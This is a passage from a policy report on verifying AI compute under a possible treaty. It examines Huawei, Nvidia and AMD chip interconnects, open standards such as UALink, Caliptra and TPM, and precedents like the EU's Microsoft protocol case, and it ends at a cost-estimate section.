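Huawei has opened parts of its AI technology, but for commercial reasons that have little to do with verification. CANN, the software layer that lets programs run on Huawei's Ascend chips, competes with Nvidia's CUDA. Most AI developers learned on CUDA, which is a large part of why they stay with Nvidia. In 2025 Huawei announced that it would release most of CANN as open-source code by the end of the year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, it promised only open interfaces that other software could connect to.

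In September 2025 Huawei also published the specification of UnifiedBus 2.0 (Lingqu in Chinese), the link between the chips in its supernodes, so that other companies could build compatible parts. ChinaTechNews still calls the link proprietary, which is fair because Huawei wrote the specification and can decide what the next version contains.

Publishing UnifiedBus could be quite useful to inspectors, because a supernode can do a great deal of work without sending data outside. Huawei gives the 8,192-chip system a peak speed of 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 8-bit precision. If a developer achieved 30% of that for 100 days, the total would be:

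8 × 10¹⁸ × 0.3 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A verification module on the outer network might pick up very little of the traffic between chips, since most of it would stay on UnifiedBus. An outside engineer could at least use the published specification to design a device that reads UnifiedBus traffic.

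Huawei might still resist the device because of the delay it would add. ChinaTechNews reports that UnifiedBus cut the time for a single hop between components from 2 microseconds to 200 nanoseconds. A device that added 100 nanoseconds would make each hop take 50% longer, and Huawei relies on fast links to make up for its weaker chips. A passive tap, which copies the signal without delaying it, would be easier for Huawei to accept.

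What a developer needs from Huawei is quite different from what an inspector needs:

| Part of the system | What Huawei offers developers | What an inspector would also need |
|---|---|---|
| CANN | Source code for most of it | Proof that a particular machine runs the published version |
| UnifiedBus | A published specification | Access to the link in use, and tests that the chips follow the specification |
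| Firmware | Finished binaries to install | The source code and a repeatable build |
| Security keys | The functions that use them | A way to check signatures without relying on Huawei |
| Production records | Nothing | The number of chips made and where they went |

Developers can use a chip without seeing its firmware, so Huawei can win customers from Nvidia without disclosing the items in the lower half of this table. Its record in Britain suggests it would show source code to selected inspectors if access to a large enough market depended on it. The production records would be harder to obtain because they could expose other companies as well.

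### What an inspection could give away

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and US officials would like to know. Even a small inspection could give them a good estimate if the chips had consecutive serial numbers. Statisticians estimate the total as *m* + *m*/*k* − 1, where *m* is the highest number in a random sample and *k* is the size of the sample. If inspectors saw 40 chips and the highest number was 820,000, they would estimate:

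820,000 + 820,000 ÷ 40 − 1 ≈ 840,500 chips

Huawei could prevent this by using random serial numbers. It would be harder to hide the total number of chips from anyone with the full list of public keys that inspectors need for remote attestation, since each chip has its own key. A treaty that limited a country's total computing power would require the number anyway. Huawei could reasonably ask the treaty body to keep it from the public and competitors.

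The yield, the share of chips that leave the factory working, is just as sensitive. In the simplest model, the share with no defects is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the average number of defects per unit area. For chips of 6 square centimetres, about 55% would have no defects at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and about 17% at 0.3. Makers often sell imperfect chips with the faulty sections switched off. An interface that reported which sections were off on thousands of chips would help outsiders estimate *D*, and hence how well SMIC was coping with export controls. Inspectors checking a training limit would not normally need this information, so the interface could leave it out.

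Revealing Huawei's suppliers is a more serious problem because some of them could face penalties. High-bandwidth memory carries a code that identifies its manufacturer, and a device with deep access to the memory might be able to read it. Some of the suppliers are already known. In 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had unknowingly made such dies for another customer and stopped supplying that customer in 2024.

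Anyone who can buy a chip and hire a laboratory can repeat that exercise. A national inspection system would cover many more chips, and could show how many contained foreign parts, when they entered service and whether supplies had continued after a ban. Such records would be very useful to American prosecutors, and a supplier that feared prosecution might stop selling to Huawei.

Britain dealt with supplier secrecy by making the inspectors Huawei employees. China would be very unlikely to let American inspectors join Huawei's staff, and the US government would not trust Chinese employees to inspect on its behalf. A treaty could instead limit the interface to the evidence needed to check compliance with the treaty, and forbid governments to use that evidence in export-control cases. The US government would probably find this ban hard to accept, because it would mean ignoring export-control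 violations that its own inspectors had found.

### How far Beijing would decide

Beijing evidently tolerated Huawei's agreement with the British government, which served China's interest in exporting telecoms equipment. But China wants AI chips mainly for its own use and treats them as essential to its security. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei as leading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency in critical technologies.

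Huawei told the British inquiry that it was 98.6% employee-owned and had no direct links to the Chinese government or military. The committee found the denial surprising, because GCHQ had explained that close ties between business and the state were normal in China. Even without owning Huawei, Beijing can control how it responds to a request for inspection. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations need official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies. It is unclear whether that rule would cover treaty inspectors, but Huawei would be unwise to give them such data without permission. The government's purchasing rules also affect Huawei's sales.

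Huawei therefore could not accept a neutral interface if Beijing opposed it, and it would probably accept one that Beijing had agreed to. Its commercial interests would still affect the details of the interface, because Chinese negotiators would need its engineers to tell them which measurements were practical. Those engineers could argue for a version that protected UnifiedBus's speed and kept production data secret. Nvidia would presumably seek similar protections in Washington.

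China's smaller AI chip makers have less influence than Huawei. Cambricon is the best known, and others include Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren. Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips. None of these companies has an inspection record comparable to Huawei's, but several are on the US Entity List and so have similar reasons to keep their suppliers secret. They have less software lock-in to protect, and a common interface would save each of them the cost of designing its own. Their main commercial worry might be that Beijing would make Huawei's design the national standard, since they would then depend on their largest domestic competitor to prove that their chips complied.

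## Proprietary and open links between AI chips

Developers split a large model across many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. An inspector would want to see that traffic. Nvidia controls the most widely used links for joining AI chips into large systems, so smaller chip makers outside China must already choose whether to depend on their largest competitor. Nvidia might fear that opening the links to inspectors would also open them to competitors.

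### NVLink and what an inspector could see

Nvidia introduced its link, NVLink, in about 2016. An ordinary network carries messages between computers, whereas NVLink lets one chip read or write another chip's memory directly. The sixth version connects 72 chips in a rack at 3.6 terabytes per second each, according to Nvidia. Its total capacity is:

72 × 3.6 TB/s ≈ 259 TB/s

At full speed, the links in one rack would carry about 22 million terabytes a day. No inspector could store that, so a practical interface would report totals, such as how much data each pair of chips exchanged. It could also keep a small sample instead, though even one part in a million would be 22 terabytes a day.

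The NVLink switches, which pass data between the chips, are a natural place to take these measurements. Petrie and Aarne mention switches among the components that engineers could repurpose for verification. But the switches are Nvidia's own, whereas another company can supply the network card. Nvidia's licence for NMX-M, its NVLink management software, is revocable, requires a paid subscription for each GPU and covers only the customer's own NVLink systems. An international inspectorate would presumably need different terms.

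### CUDA and the cost of leaving

Most of Nvidia's lock-in comes from software. Developers program its chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia released in 2007. It includes a compiler and libraries of fast routines for common AI operations. Programs written for CUDA must be converted before they can run on AMD's or Huawei's chips.

AMD's ROCm imitates much of the programming interface of Nvidia's CUDA to make code easier to convert. Popular AI frameworks such as PyTorch also hide most of CUDA from their users. But a company that has tuned its own routines for Nvidia's chips has to tune them again for another maker's, and then find out why some are slow or produce slightly different results. Attempts to move work to Huawei's chips ran into problems like these.

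CUDA and NVLink strengthen each other. Nvidia's communication library uses NVLink efficiently, so a developer can spread a program across 72 chips without writing much of the code that moves the data. A competitor has to match the chip, the link and the software before a large customer can switch easily.

### The terms of NVLink Fusion

In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their chips to its systems. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* reports that, under the original terms, a company could combine its own general-purpose processor with Nvidia's GPUs, or its own accelerator with Nvidia's processor, but could not replace both Nvidia chips. An outside accelerator would connect through a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that Nvidia supplies and the other company builds into its package. Nvidia did not license the full NVLink design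 for others to implement.

ServeTheHome thought the ban on replacing both chips was a licensing restriction with no technical cause. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Offers NVLink a la Carte* (2025) also inferred that licensees had to use an Nvidia chip at one end of each link, so that Nvidia would earn something from every system.

The rule seems to have loosened since. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that Amazon would use NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 accelerator, and mentioned Amazon's own Graviton processors as part of the same deployment. Amazon would still use Nvidia's chiplet and switches. Nvidia argues to such customers that developing a complete rack on their own can cost billions of dollars and take years.

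More companies joined in 2026. The American start-up d-Matrix said in September that it would connect its accelerators over NVLink in Nvidia's racks. That month Nvidia also agreed to buy $3.5 billion of convertible bonds from the Taiwanese chip maker MediaTek, which will adopt the technology. *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI* (Patrizio, 2026) notes that the arrangement helps lock customers in, and that NVLink Fusion will not connect to AMD's processors. In November the South Korean chip maker Rebellions adopted NVLink Fusion for what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI infrastructure", with the support of the country's science ministry. South Korea's government wanted domestic chips but was evidently willing to let them depend on an American company's link.

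Access to Nvidia's system can also end. IBM once built processors with NVLink ports, but it and Nvidia failed to agree on the next generation of supercomputers for two US government laboratories. According to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers*, IBM then left the ports off its Power10 processor, although it could technically have included them, and AMD won the supercomputer contracts.

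### AMD and UALink

In May 2024, AMD and seven other companies, including Intel, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, announced a common alternative to Nvidia's NVLink, which became Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink). AMD contributed heavily to the design, which uses the memory-sharing protocol from its Infinity Fabric link, according to ABI Research's *UALink versus NVLink*. Forrest Norrod, AMD's data-centre chief, said in a statement published by TechPowerUp that the company wanted to "solidify an open AI ecosystem".

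The UALink Consortium released its first specification on 8 April 2025. It covers links of 200 gigabits per second per lane between up to 1,024 accelerators, according to AIwire's *UALink Consortium Releases the Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Specification* (2025). Like NVLink, it lets one chip load data from another's memory or store data there. The consortium claimed that useful data could take up 93% of peak bandwidth and that the simple design would need less silicon and power, according to insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025).

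Version 2.0 followed in April 2026. It lets switches do some of the arithmetic as data passes through. It also separates the protocol from the physical connection, so engineers can raise the speed without changing software. Anyone can download the specifications, but according to StorageNewsletter, the programme for testing whether products comply is only planned.

Membership grew from more than 65 companies in January 2025 to more than 115 by the end of that year. TechPowerUp reported that Alibaba joined the board alongside Apple and Synopsys. A Chinese company that designs AI chips has therefore helped govern an American-led hardware standard. This is encouraging for a neutral verification interface, although Alibaba joined to build better systems and did not have to let anyone inspect them.

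The products have been slower to arrive. AMD's rack-scale system, Helios, which has 72 accelerators in 18 trays, went into full production in July 2026, according to *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (ServerNews, 2026). *AMD unveils Helios rack-scale AI platform to target hyperscale buildouts* (Chen, 2026) describes it as an open alternative to competing racks. But the first Helios systems send UALink's messages over Ethernet, the common networking standard, rather than through switches built for UALink. *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Shilov, 2026) warned that this could reduce performance.

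In December Marvell, which also works with Nvidia on NVLink Fusion, cancelled its native UALink switches to concentrate on Ethernet-based ones. Its chief executive said that "Ethernet always wins" (Shilov, 2026, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*). Converge Digest had reported earlier in the year that UALink products were due in 2027. Some may still appear, but so far UALink has many more members than finished products.

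An inspector might do better with Ethernet because many companies make Ethernet switches and monitoring equipment, so the inspector could probably find a supplier even if one chip maker refused to help. The inspector would still have to understand the UALink messages inside the Ethernet packets, which the published specification explains. If the chips encrypted the traffic, the inspector would see how much data moved and between which chips, but not its contents.

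### Why challengers like common standards

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) analyzes products that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. With AI chips, this benefit is mostly indirect, because a popular chip attracts more software and more engineers who know it. The paper finds that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favor it.

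A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose two firms sell chips with no production cost, and buyers differ evenly in how much they value a chip, up to a maximum of 100. Every buyer also gets a network benefit, which is *v*₁ for the leader's chip and *v*₂ for the challenger's. If the firms sell quantities *x*₁ and *x*₂, the leader can charge 100 + *v*₁ − (*x*₁ + *x*₂). When each firm chooses its best quantity given the other's, the leader sells:

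*x*₁ = (100 + 2*v*₁ − *v*₂) ÷ 3

The leader's profit is *x*₁², and the challenger's formula is the same with the two benefits swapped. If the leader's network benefit is 40 and the challenger's is 10, the leader earns about 3,211 and the challenger 711. If the chips become fully compatible, each company has the combined benefit of 50 and earns 2,500. The challenger's profit rises to 3.5 times its previous level, while the leader's falls by 22%.

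The leader would gain from compatibility only if the shared benefit rose above 70 as a result, for instance because compatibility attracted many new uses. Otherwise the challenger would have to pay the leader to accept it. Compatibility raises total profit from about 3,922 to 5,000, so a deal could benefit both firms if they can agree on a price and competition law allows it.

The theory fits AMD and Nvidia fairly well. AMD's data-centre revenue is less than a tenth of Nvidia's total revenue, and few customers would choose AMD for a link that only AMD's chips could use. AMD lost little by giving away part of Infinity Fabric, and it gained partners who might build switches for it. Nvidia had no similar reason to join UALink, and xpu.pub called persuading it to adopt the standard "a nonstarter" because UALink would help AMD and other competitors.

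NVLink Fusion also fits this model. Nvidia sells limited compatibility to companies whose chips add to its network and withholds it from its strongest direct competitor. Nvidia can therefore profit from custom chips that its largest customers would probably build anyway.

The simple theory suggests that smaller chip makers such as d-Matrix and Rebellions should prefer an open link, but these two chose NVLink. Katz and Shapiro's emphasis on expectations may explain this, since buyers care about which network will be large when they use the product. NVLink switches exist now, and a start-up may not survive waiting several years for an open alternative. Amazon plans to use NVLink in some Trainium4 systems and UALink in others, according to Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025).

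AMD's support for open standards therefore depends on its position in the market, and it might weaken if AMD became the leader. This support is also weak evidence of how AMD would respond to inspection, because AMD gains customers from a common link but would face an auditor with a verification interface. AMD's part in Caliptra, a shared security design, is more relevant evidence.

### Evidence is not interchangeability

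A link that makes chips interchangeable would standardise different things from an interface that reports evidence. To work on NVLink, a rival's accelerator would have to match its electrical signals, timing and memory rules exactly, at full speed. An inspector only needs each maker's system to produce a report in a common format, for example a signed statement that chip 14 sent 2.1 million gigabytes to chip 15 in the past hour.

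| | Open link between chips | Interface that reports evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What makers must agree on | Signals, timing and how chips share memory | The contents and format of a signed report |
| What a customer can do | Connect different makers' chips | Show any maker's chips to the same inspector |
| Effect on CUDA programs | None directly, but mixing chips makes it easier to switch gradually | None |
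| Effect on speed | The link carries the main data | Small, if reports use a separate channel |
| Main beneficiary | Challengers and large buyers | Inspectors |

In the same model, suppose a reporting interface costs each firm 1 unit per chip and leaves both networks unchanged. The leader's profit falls by 1.2% and the challenger's by 2.5%, so the same cost per chip takes a larger share of the smaller firm's profit. If the published documents also help the challenger raise its network benefit from 10 to 12, the leader's profit falls by 3.5% and the challenger's rises by about 8%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that Nvidia should worry mainly about what the documentation reveals to competitors, and that AMD would not necessarily benefit.

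The less inspectors trust Nvidia, the more its documentation has to reveal. If they accept traffic totals signed by Nvidia's own switches, the company can keep the internal workings of NVLink secret. If they want to check the totals, they need the protocol so that they can read the packets themselves. Inspectors from a rival state would probably want to check. The documents they receive could help a competitor build a compatible switch, though the competitor would still need fast circuits, a licence for any patents and customers willing to rely on it.

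Negotiators could reduce this risk by having a small cleared team read the protocol and publish only the report format, but that would conflict with the aim of letting anyone study the interface. As a compromise, they could publish everything about the part that measures and signs, and keep the rest of the link confidential.

Comparable reports could cause Nvidia a smaller problem. If every maker counted operations in the same way, customers might use the figures to compare how much useful work each chip did for the money. Nvidia might do well in that comparison, but it would lose some control over how buyers judge its products. The treaty could limit the figures to inspectors, although data-centre operators would still have their own figures.

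None of this would make it much easier for customers to leave CUDA or NVLink, so protecting its lock-in gives Nvidia little reason to oppose an interface that only reports evidence. It gives Nvidia more reason to oppose inspectors' demands for the full protocol, since a government that obtained it for inspection might later make it available to competitors.

### When Europe ordered Microsoft to disclose its protocols

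The European Commission's case against Microsoft shows how a dominant company may respond when a government demands its protocols. Office servers manage users' accounts, shared files and printers. Microsoft's Windows servers communicated with Windows PCs through protocols that Microsoft had not fully documented, so competitors' servers worked less well with those PCs. Sun Microsystems, a server maker, asked for the information and complained to the Commission when Microsoft refused.

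| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1998 | Sun complains to the Commission |
| March 2004 | The Commission fines Microsoft €497 million and gives it 120 days to disclose the protocols |
| July 2006 | The Commission imposes a €280.5 million penalty for incomplete documentation |
| September 2007 | The EU's Court of First Instance upholds most of the 2004 decision |
| October 2007 | Microsoft offers the information for a flat €10,000 |
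| February 2008 | The Commission imposes an €899 million penalty for Microsoft's earlier fees |
| June 2012 | The EU's General Court reduces that penalty to €860 million |

The 2004 fine also covered Microsoft's practice of including its media player in Windows. The later penalties concerned the protocols alone.

The Commission wanted Microsoft to provide specifications complete enough for competitors to write compatible software, not to publish the source code of Windows. Microsoft said in early 2006 that it had produced more than 12,000 pages of documentation, but the independent computer scientist monitoring the case had found the documentation unusable for a real development project. Microsoft also offered to let licensees read some of its source code, but the Commission did not accept this as a substitute for a specification, since programmers would have to work out the protocols from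 thousands of lines of code. The July 2006 penalty was €1.5 million for each of the 187 days from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006.

The parties then disagreed about fees. Microsoft had first asked for 3.87% of a licensee's product revenue for its patents and 2.98% for the secret information. Such royalties were an obstacle for Samba, a free program that lets other systems act as Windows file servers, because its developers could not collect a royalty on copies that anyone could make. Under the October 2007 terms, the information cost a one-time fee of €10,000, and the optional patent licence cost 0.4% of revenue. A foundation acting for Samba paid the flat fee that December.

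Sun had settled long before then, in April 2004, days after the Commission's decision. Microsoft paid it almost $2 billion in a deal that covered antitrust claims, patents and royalties. A company that campaigns for open interfaces may stop if the market leader pays it enough, which is a risk for negotiators who count on AMD as an ally.

Disclosure led to a competing product, Samba 4.0, whose developers used the documentation. Samba 4.0 could manage a network of Windows PCs as Microsoft's own servers did, but it was released in December 2012, nearly nine years after the Commission's order and fourteen years after Sun's complaint. Windows remained the usual choice for this job. Microsoft, which had $60 billion in revenue in its 2008 financial year, could afford the penalties of about €1.64 billion in total.

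An order to open NVLink could run into the same disputes over whether the documents were complete and how much Nvidia could charge for them. A reporting interface should be easier to specify because it covers less. The order could also include a practical test of completeness. For example, an outside team would have six months to build a working reader using only the documents, and Nvidia would pay a daily penalty until the team succeeded. The order could set the fee at zero from the start.

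EU law now allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, or about $63 million a day at Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. The Commission would first have to show that Nvidia was dominant and that its refusal harmed competition. An inspector's need for evidence would not meet that test, and an order against Nvidia would not bind AMD or Huawei. Competition law might force Nvidia to help its rivals, but it is a poor way to get an interface that applies equally to every chip maker.

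## Shared security hardware adopted under pressure from large buyers

Large customers can sometimes get chip makers to share a design without going to court. Competitors have agreed on two common roots of trust, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) for ordinary computers and Caliptra for data-centre chips. Both provide part of what a neutral verification interface would, because they let an outsider check a machine's identity and which software it started with.

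### A security chip that rival makers agreed on

In October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to make personal computers more secure. The Trusted Computing Group, which succeeded it in 2003, also included AMD. According to *History of the TPM*, a textbook chapter, the engineers wanted PCs to be safe enough for internet commerce but had to keep the security chip very cheap, so they moved everything they could into software.

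The TPM stores secret keys and keeps a record of what the computer has loaded. As the computer starts, each program takes a hash of the next one before running it. The TPM adds each new hash to a register in this way:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

Software cannot set the register directly, so the register's final value depends on every program and on their order. If someone alters the second of five programs, the final value changes, and nobody can feasibly find a further measurement that would restore the expected value. The TPM does not stop the altered program from running, but it can sign the value and send it to an outsider who knows what it should be.

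In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), Monty Wiseman, who worked on the early TPM specification, recalls that five or six competing vendors had five or six different interfaces, and that getting them to agree on one was his biggest challenge at the time. The first widely used version, released in 2003, still needed different drivers for different makers' chips. Version 1.2 fixed most of this.

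The group left protection against physical attack out of the standard so that makers could compete on it. That probably made agreement easier, because each company still had something of its own to sell. Treaty negotiators could not leave this protection out, because the inspected state would have the chips in its own buildings.

### What the purchasing rules changed

In 2006 the US Army decided to require a TPM in all its new computers, as Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the requirement to the whole department, covering new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers "where such technology is available". Officials who bought a computer without a TPM when one was available had to justify it in writing.

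The rule came too late to explain why makers adopted the chip. IBM used it first, and Hewlett-Packard and Dell soon followed. According to the textbook, it was difficult to find a commercial PC without one by 2005, but that date may be early, since eWeek put TPM shipments that year at around 20 million, enough for roughly a tenth of the PCs sold. By the time the department's memo came out, virtually all computers for corporate and government customers had a TPM, according to Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007), so the department was mostly asking for what it could already buy. Its rule may have discouraged makers from dropping the chip to save money, though there is no direct evidence of this.

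The rule also did little to get people to use the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group had recommended that users choose whether to turn it on, so several large makers shipped it switched off. The group later concluded that this policy had held back the use of more than 400 million chips. In Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*, Stephen Sprague, whose company sold TPM consulting, gave the industry's estimate that no more than 1 to 2% were in use, though he had no exact count. An official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told SC Media much the same about the defence networks the agency supported, even though the Defense Department had insisted on buying the chips.

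Microsoft had more influence. From July 2016 it required makers of new Windows 10 computers to include TPM 2.0 and switch it on by default. In October 2021 it made TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement for Windows 11, which affected people who already owned a PC. To upgrade, some only had to change a setting, because their main processor had a TPM in its firmware, while others needed a new computer. By 2024, TPMs were widely used to protect encrypted disks, according to the NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024). Disk encryption was spreading for other reasons too, so Microsoft's rules explain only part of the change.

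For AI chips, the equivalent of the Defense Department's mistake would be to require a verification interface in every chip but impose no consequence on operators who leave it off.

### China's rival module

A TPM holds the keys to a computer's disk and its identity, so a hidden weakness in a foreign TPM could expose both. China has restricted foreign encryption products since 1999. Its rules required them to have a certificate from the state cryptography office, and ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, cites reports that only Chinese-owned companies could obtain one in practice. The office began to consider TPMs in 2007. By 2015 it was treating them as encryption products that needed certification, according to the International Cryptographic Module Conference's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), and no foreign encryption product could lawfully be sold or used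 in the country.

China also wanted a system with its own intellectual property, and in 2006 the government set up a trusted-computing group to develop one, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The group's standard, published in December 2007, became the basis of the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The TCM does a similar job to the TPM but uses Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encrypting larger amounts of data.

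At that point the two systems could not easily share a design, because the TPM's engineers had hard-coded one American hash algorithm, SHA-1, throughout version 1.2.

### How TPM 2.0 made room for national algorithms

The redesign began because of a weakness in the SHA-1 hash algorithm, not because of China's objection. Around 2005, cryptographers found a way to produce two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash in about 2⁶³ calculations instead of 2⁸⁰, or about 131,000 times fewer. The attack did not affect the way TPMs used SHA-1, but the engineers expected attacks to improve, so they decided that the next version should not depend on any one algorithm.

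In TPM 2.0, each key, hash and signature carries a number that identifies its algorithm, such as 000B for SHA-256 or 0012 for China's SM3. According to *History of the TPM*, the Trusted Computing Group can add or remove algorithms without rewriting the specification. A Chinese maker can therefore use SM3, and an American maker SHA-256, in TPMs that share the same set of commands.

The Trusted Computing Group announced in June 2015 that the specification had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889:2015. Twenty-three countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had voted for it. Germany had not, and its standards body, DIN, had asked the group to withdraw the proposal, partly because the group had skipped a required review of the previous edition.

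The Chinese and international designs became more similar after the vote. Chinese members of the Trusted Computing Group proposed a way to add SM2 encryption, and the group included it in a draft that finished public review in July 2020. China's 2022 revision of its TCM standard refers to the ISO standard for its commands and data structures.

### The distrust that remained

The compromise settled which algorithms a chip could use but not who could make it, so a foreign TPM still counted as foreign even if it ran SM2. Microsoft released Windows 11 six years after China had voted for the standard. Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* reports that many people in China could not install it because their computers had no TPM. One user complained that Dell had left the chip out of its Chinese laptops to comply with government policy.

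Server makers still build separate versions for China. Lenovo's *Enable TPM*, a page of a server manual, says that customers in mainland China cannot have a built-in TPM but can install a TCM or TPM card. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page warns that a TPM made for the Chinese market by the local company NationZ does not work with an encryption feature of VMware's server software. A published standard therefore does not guarantee that every TPM will work with the same software.

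The restrictions have loosened somewhat. China's 2019 encryption law seems to remove most limits on foreign commercial encryption but keeps import controls and security reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Encryption Law*. In 2024 the government also dropped a plan to require the TCM in office printers and copiers after foreign makers complained about the cost of replacing TPMs. But China is still developing its own rules for servers, and consulted on a revised standard between February and April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on draft revised national standard* (2026)).

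Huawei's servers show how far the Chinese approach has moved from the TPM. In Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0*, the root of trust sits in the controller that manages the server's power, so it starts before the main processor. It measures the software with a TCM chip, and if it finds something unauthorised, it can stop a program, switch off processor cores or restart the server. Huawei presents this change from measurement to control as progress, but Nvidia has campaigned against kill switches and would see this as one.

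Treaty negotiators could allow both American and Chinese algorithms, as TPM 2.0 does. Each AI chip could sign its report twice, once with an American algorithm and once with China's SM2, and each inspector would check the signature they trusted. An SM2 signature adds only 64 bytes. But a chip with a hidden flaw could still put two valid signatures on a false report.

Inspectors would therefore have to check the manufactured chips as well as the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and testing them extensively, with detailed imaging of at least some. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be:

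1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance would be only about 10% for 100 altered chips. A larger sample would raise it but would mean destroying or delaying more chips.

### What Caliptra does when a chip starts

Caliptra is a security block built into the data-centre chip itself, not placed beside it on the circuit board. *Securing the Boot Process* describes the separate roots of trust that Google and Microsoft had earlier built for their servers, called Titan and Cerberus. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* suggests that the project began because the two companies wanted different roots of trust. A shared design would spare a supplier from building one for each customer.

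AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra together and made it open source in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. When a chip with Caliptra starts up, the block works roughly as follows:

1. Permanent code in the block runs first and tests the block's cryptographic circuits.
2. The hardware uses secret values, set when the chip was made, to derive the chip's identity key. It keeps this key in a vault. Firmware can ask the vault to use a key but cannot read it.
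3. The permanent code checks the signature and version number of Caliptra's own firmware. The chip's owner, such as a cloud company, can require its own signature in addition to the maker's.
4. The block hashes this firmware and combines the hash with an existing secret to create a new key. Altered firmware would get a different key, so it could not pass for the original.
5. Caliptra then measures the firmware that the rest of the chip will run, along with important settings. It records the results in registers that work like those of a TPM.
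6. When an outsider sends a random number, the hardware signs the recorded values together with that number. The firmware can request this signature but cannot change the values or choose the key.

*Caliptra* (2023), a Hot Chips conference presentation, describes the vault and the signing rules. Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) describes the measurements and the signed report.

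Caliptra could therefore give an inspector a chip's identity and firmware version, but no information about what the chip computes. The CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that now runs the project, points out that Caliptra operates only during start-up and upgrades, so it cannot measurably slow the chip. An interface that counted training operations would have to run all the time and connect to many more parts of the chip, so makers would have more reason to object.

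### What is open and what stays closed

The project publishes its specification, firmware and RTL (the description from which engineers generate the circuits). Each chip maker must fit the block into its own product, and much of what surrounds it remains private.

| Part | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Caliptra's specification, circuit description and firmware | Anyone |
| The noise source for random numbers and the storage for permanent secrets | The chip maker, which supplies its own |
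| The physical layout of the finished chip | The chip maker and its factory |
| The process that puts secrets and certificates into each chip | The chip maker and its factory |
| Firmware for the rest of the chip | Usually only the maker, though Caliptra records its hash |

The last row matters most to an inspector, because a hash does not show what the firmware does.

Anyone can contribute to the Caliptra design or build it into a chip. A committee of the four founders settles major technical disputes by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Nvidia therefore cannot block a change alone, but any two of the four can. This arrangement is fairly neutral between the companies but not at all between countries, because all four are American. A treaty body could start from the published design and set up its own committee. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks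 Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, among the core members, so there is already a slight Chinese connection.

A search in December 2026 found no list of finished products that contain Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to put it into Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips, and ABI Research reports that cloud companies increasingly build it in. It is unclear whether AMD's commitment covers its AI accelerators or whether any Nvidia GPU includes Caliptra. Still, AMD has promised to put a security design it does not control into a major product line.

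### Independent review without publication

A maker can also let outsiders check its firmware without publishing it. Large cloud companies used to commission their own security audits of suppliers' products and keep the results private. A supplier might go through several similar audits, and smaller customers saw none of the results. In October 2023, Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project to replace this system with a common one, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.).

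Under this scheme the device maker hires an approved review company, which examines the firmware against a standard checklist and signs a short report for buyers. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), the review gives no pass or fail result. The report assures buyers that a review took place and followed a common method, and the buyers decide whether the findings are acceptable.

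Microsoft paid for one such review of Caliptra itself. The security company NCC Group examined version 0.9 in August and September 2023 and published its findings that October in its *Public Report* (2023). The review took up to two months for a small block whose code was already open.

S.A.F.E. resembles Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code, except that commercial reviewers do the work and every maker can use the same method. A rival state would probably reject a reviewer that the chip maker had chosen and paid. A treaty could let each side approve its own reviewers, but the US government might then refuse to let a Chinese company read Nvidia's code. Using reviewers from a country both sides trusted might solve this, if they could agree on one.

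### What opening the firmware would cost

None of the companies has published a full account of these costs. The estimates below are only illustrative and assume that an engineer costs $400,000 a year, an outside reviewer costs $2,500 a day, and a large maker has five product lines with four firmware releases a year.

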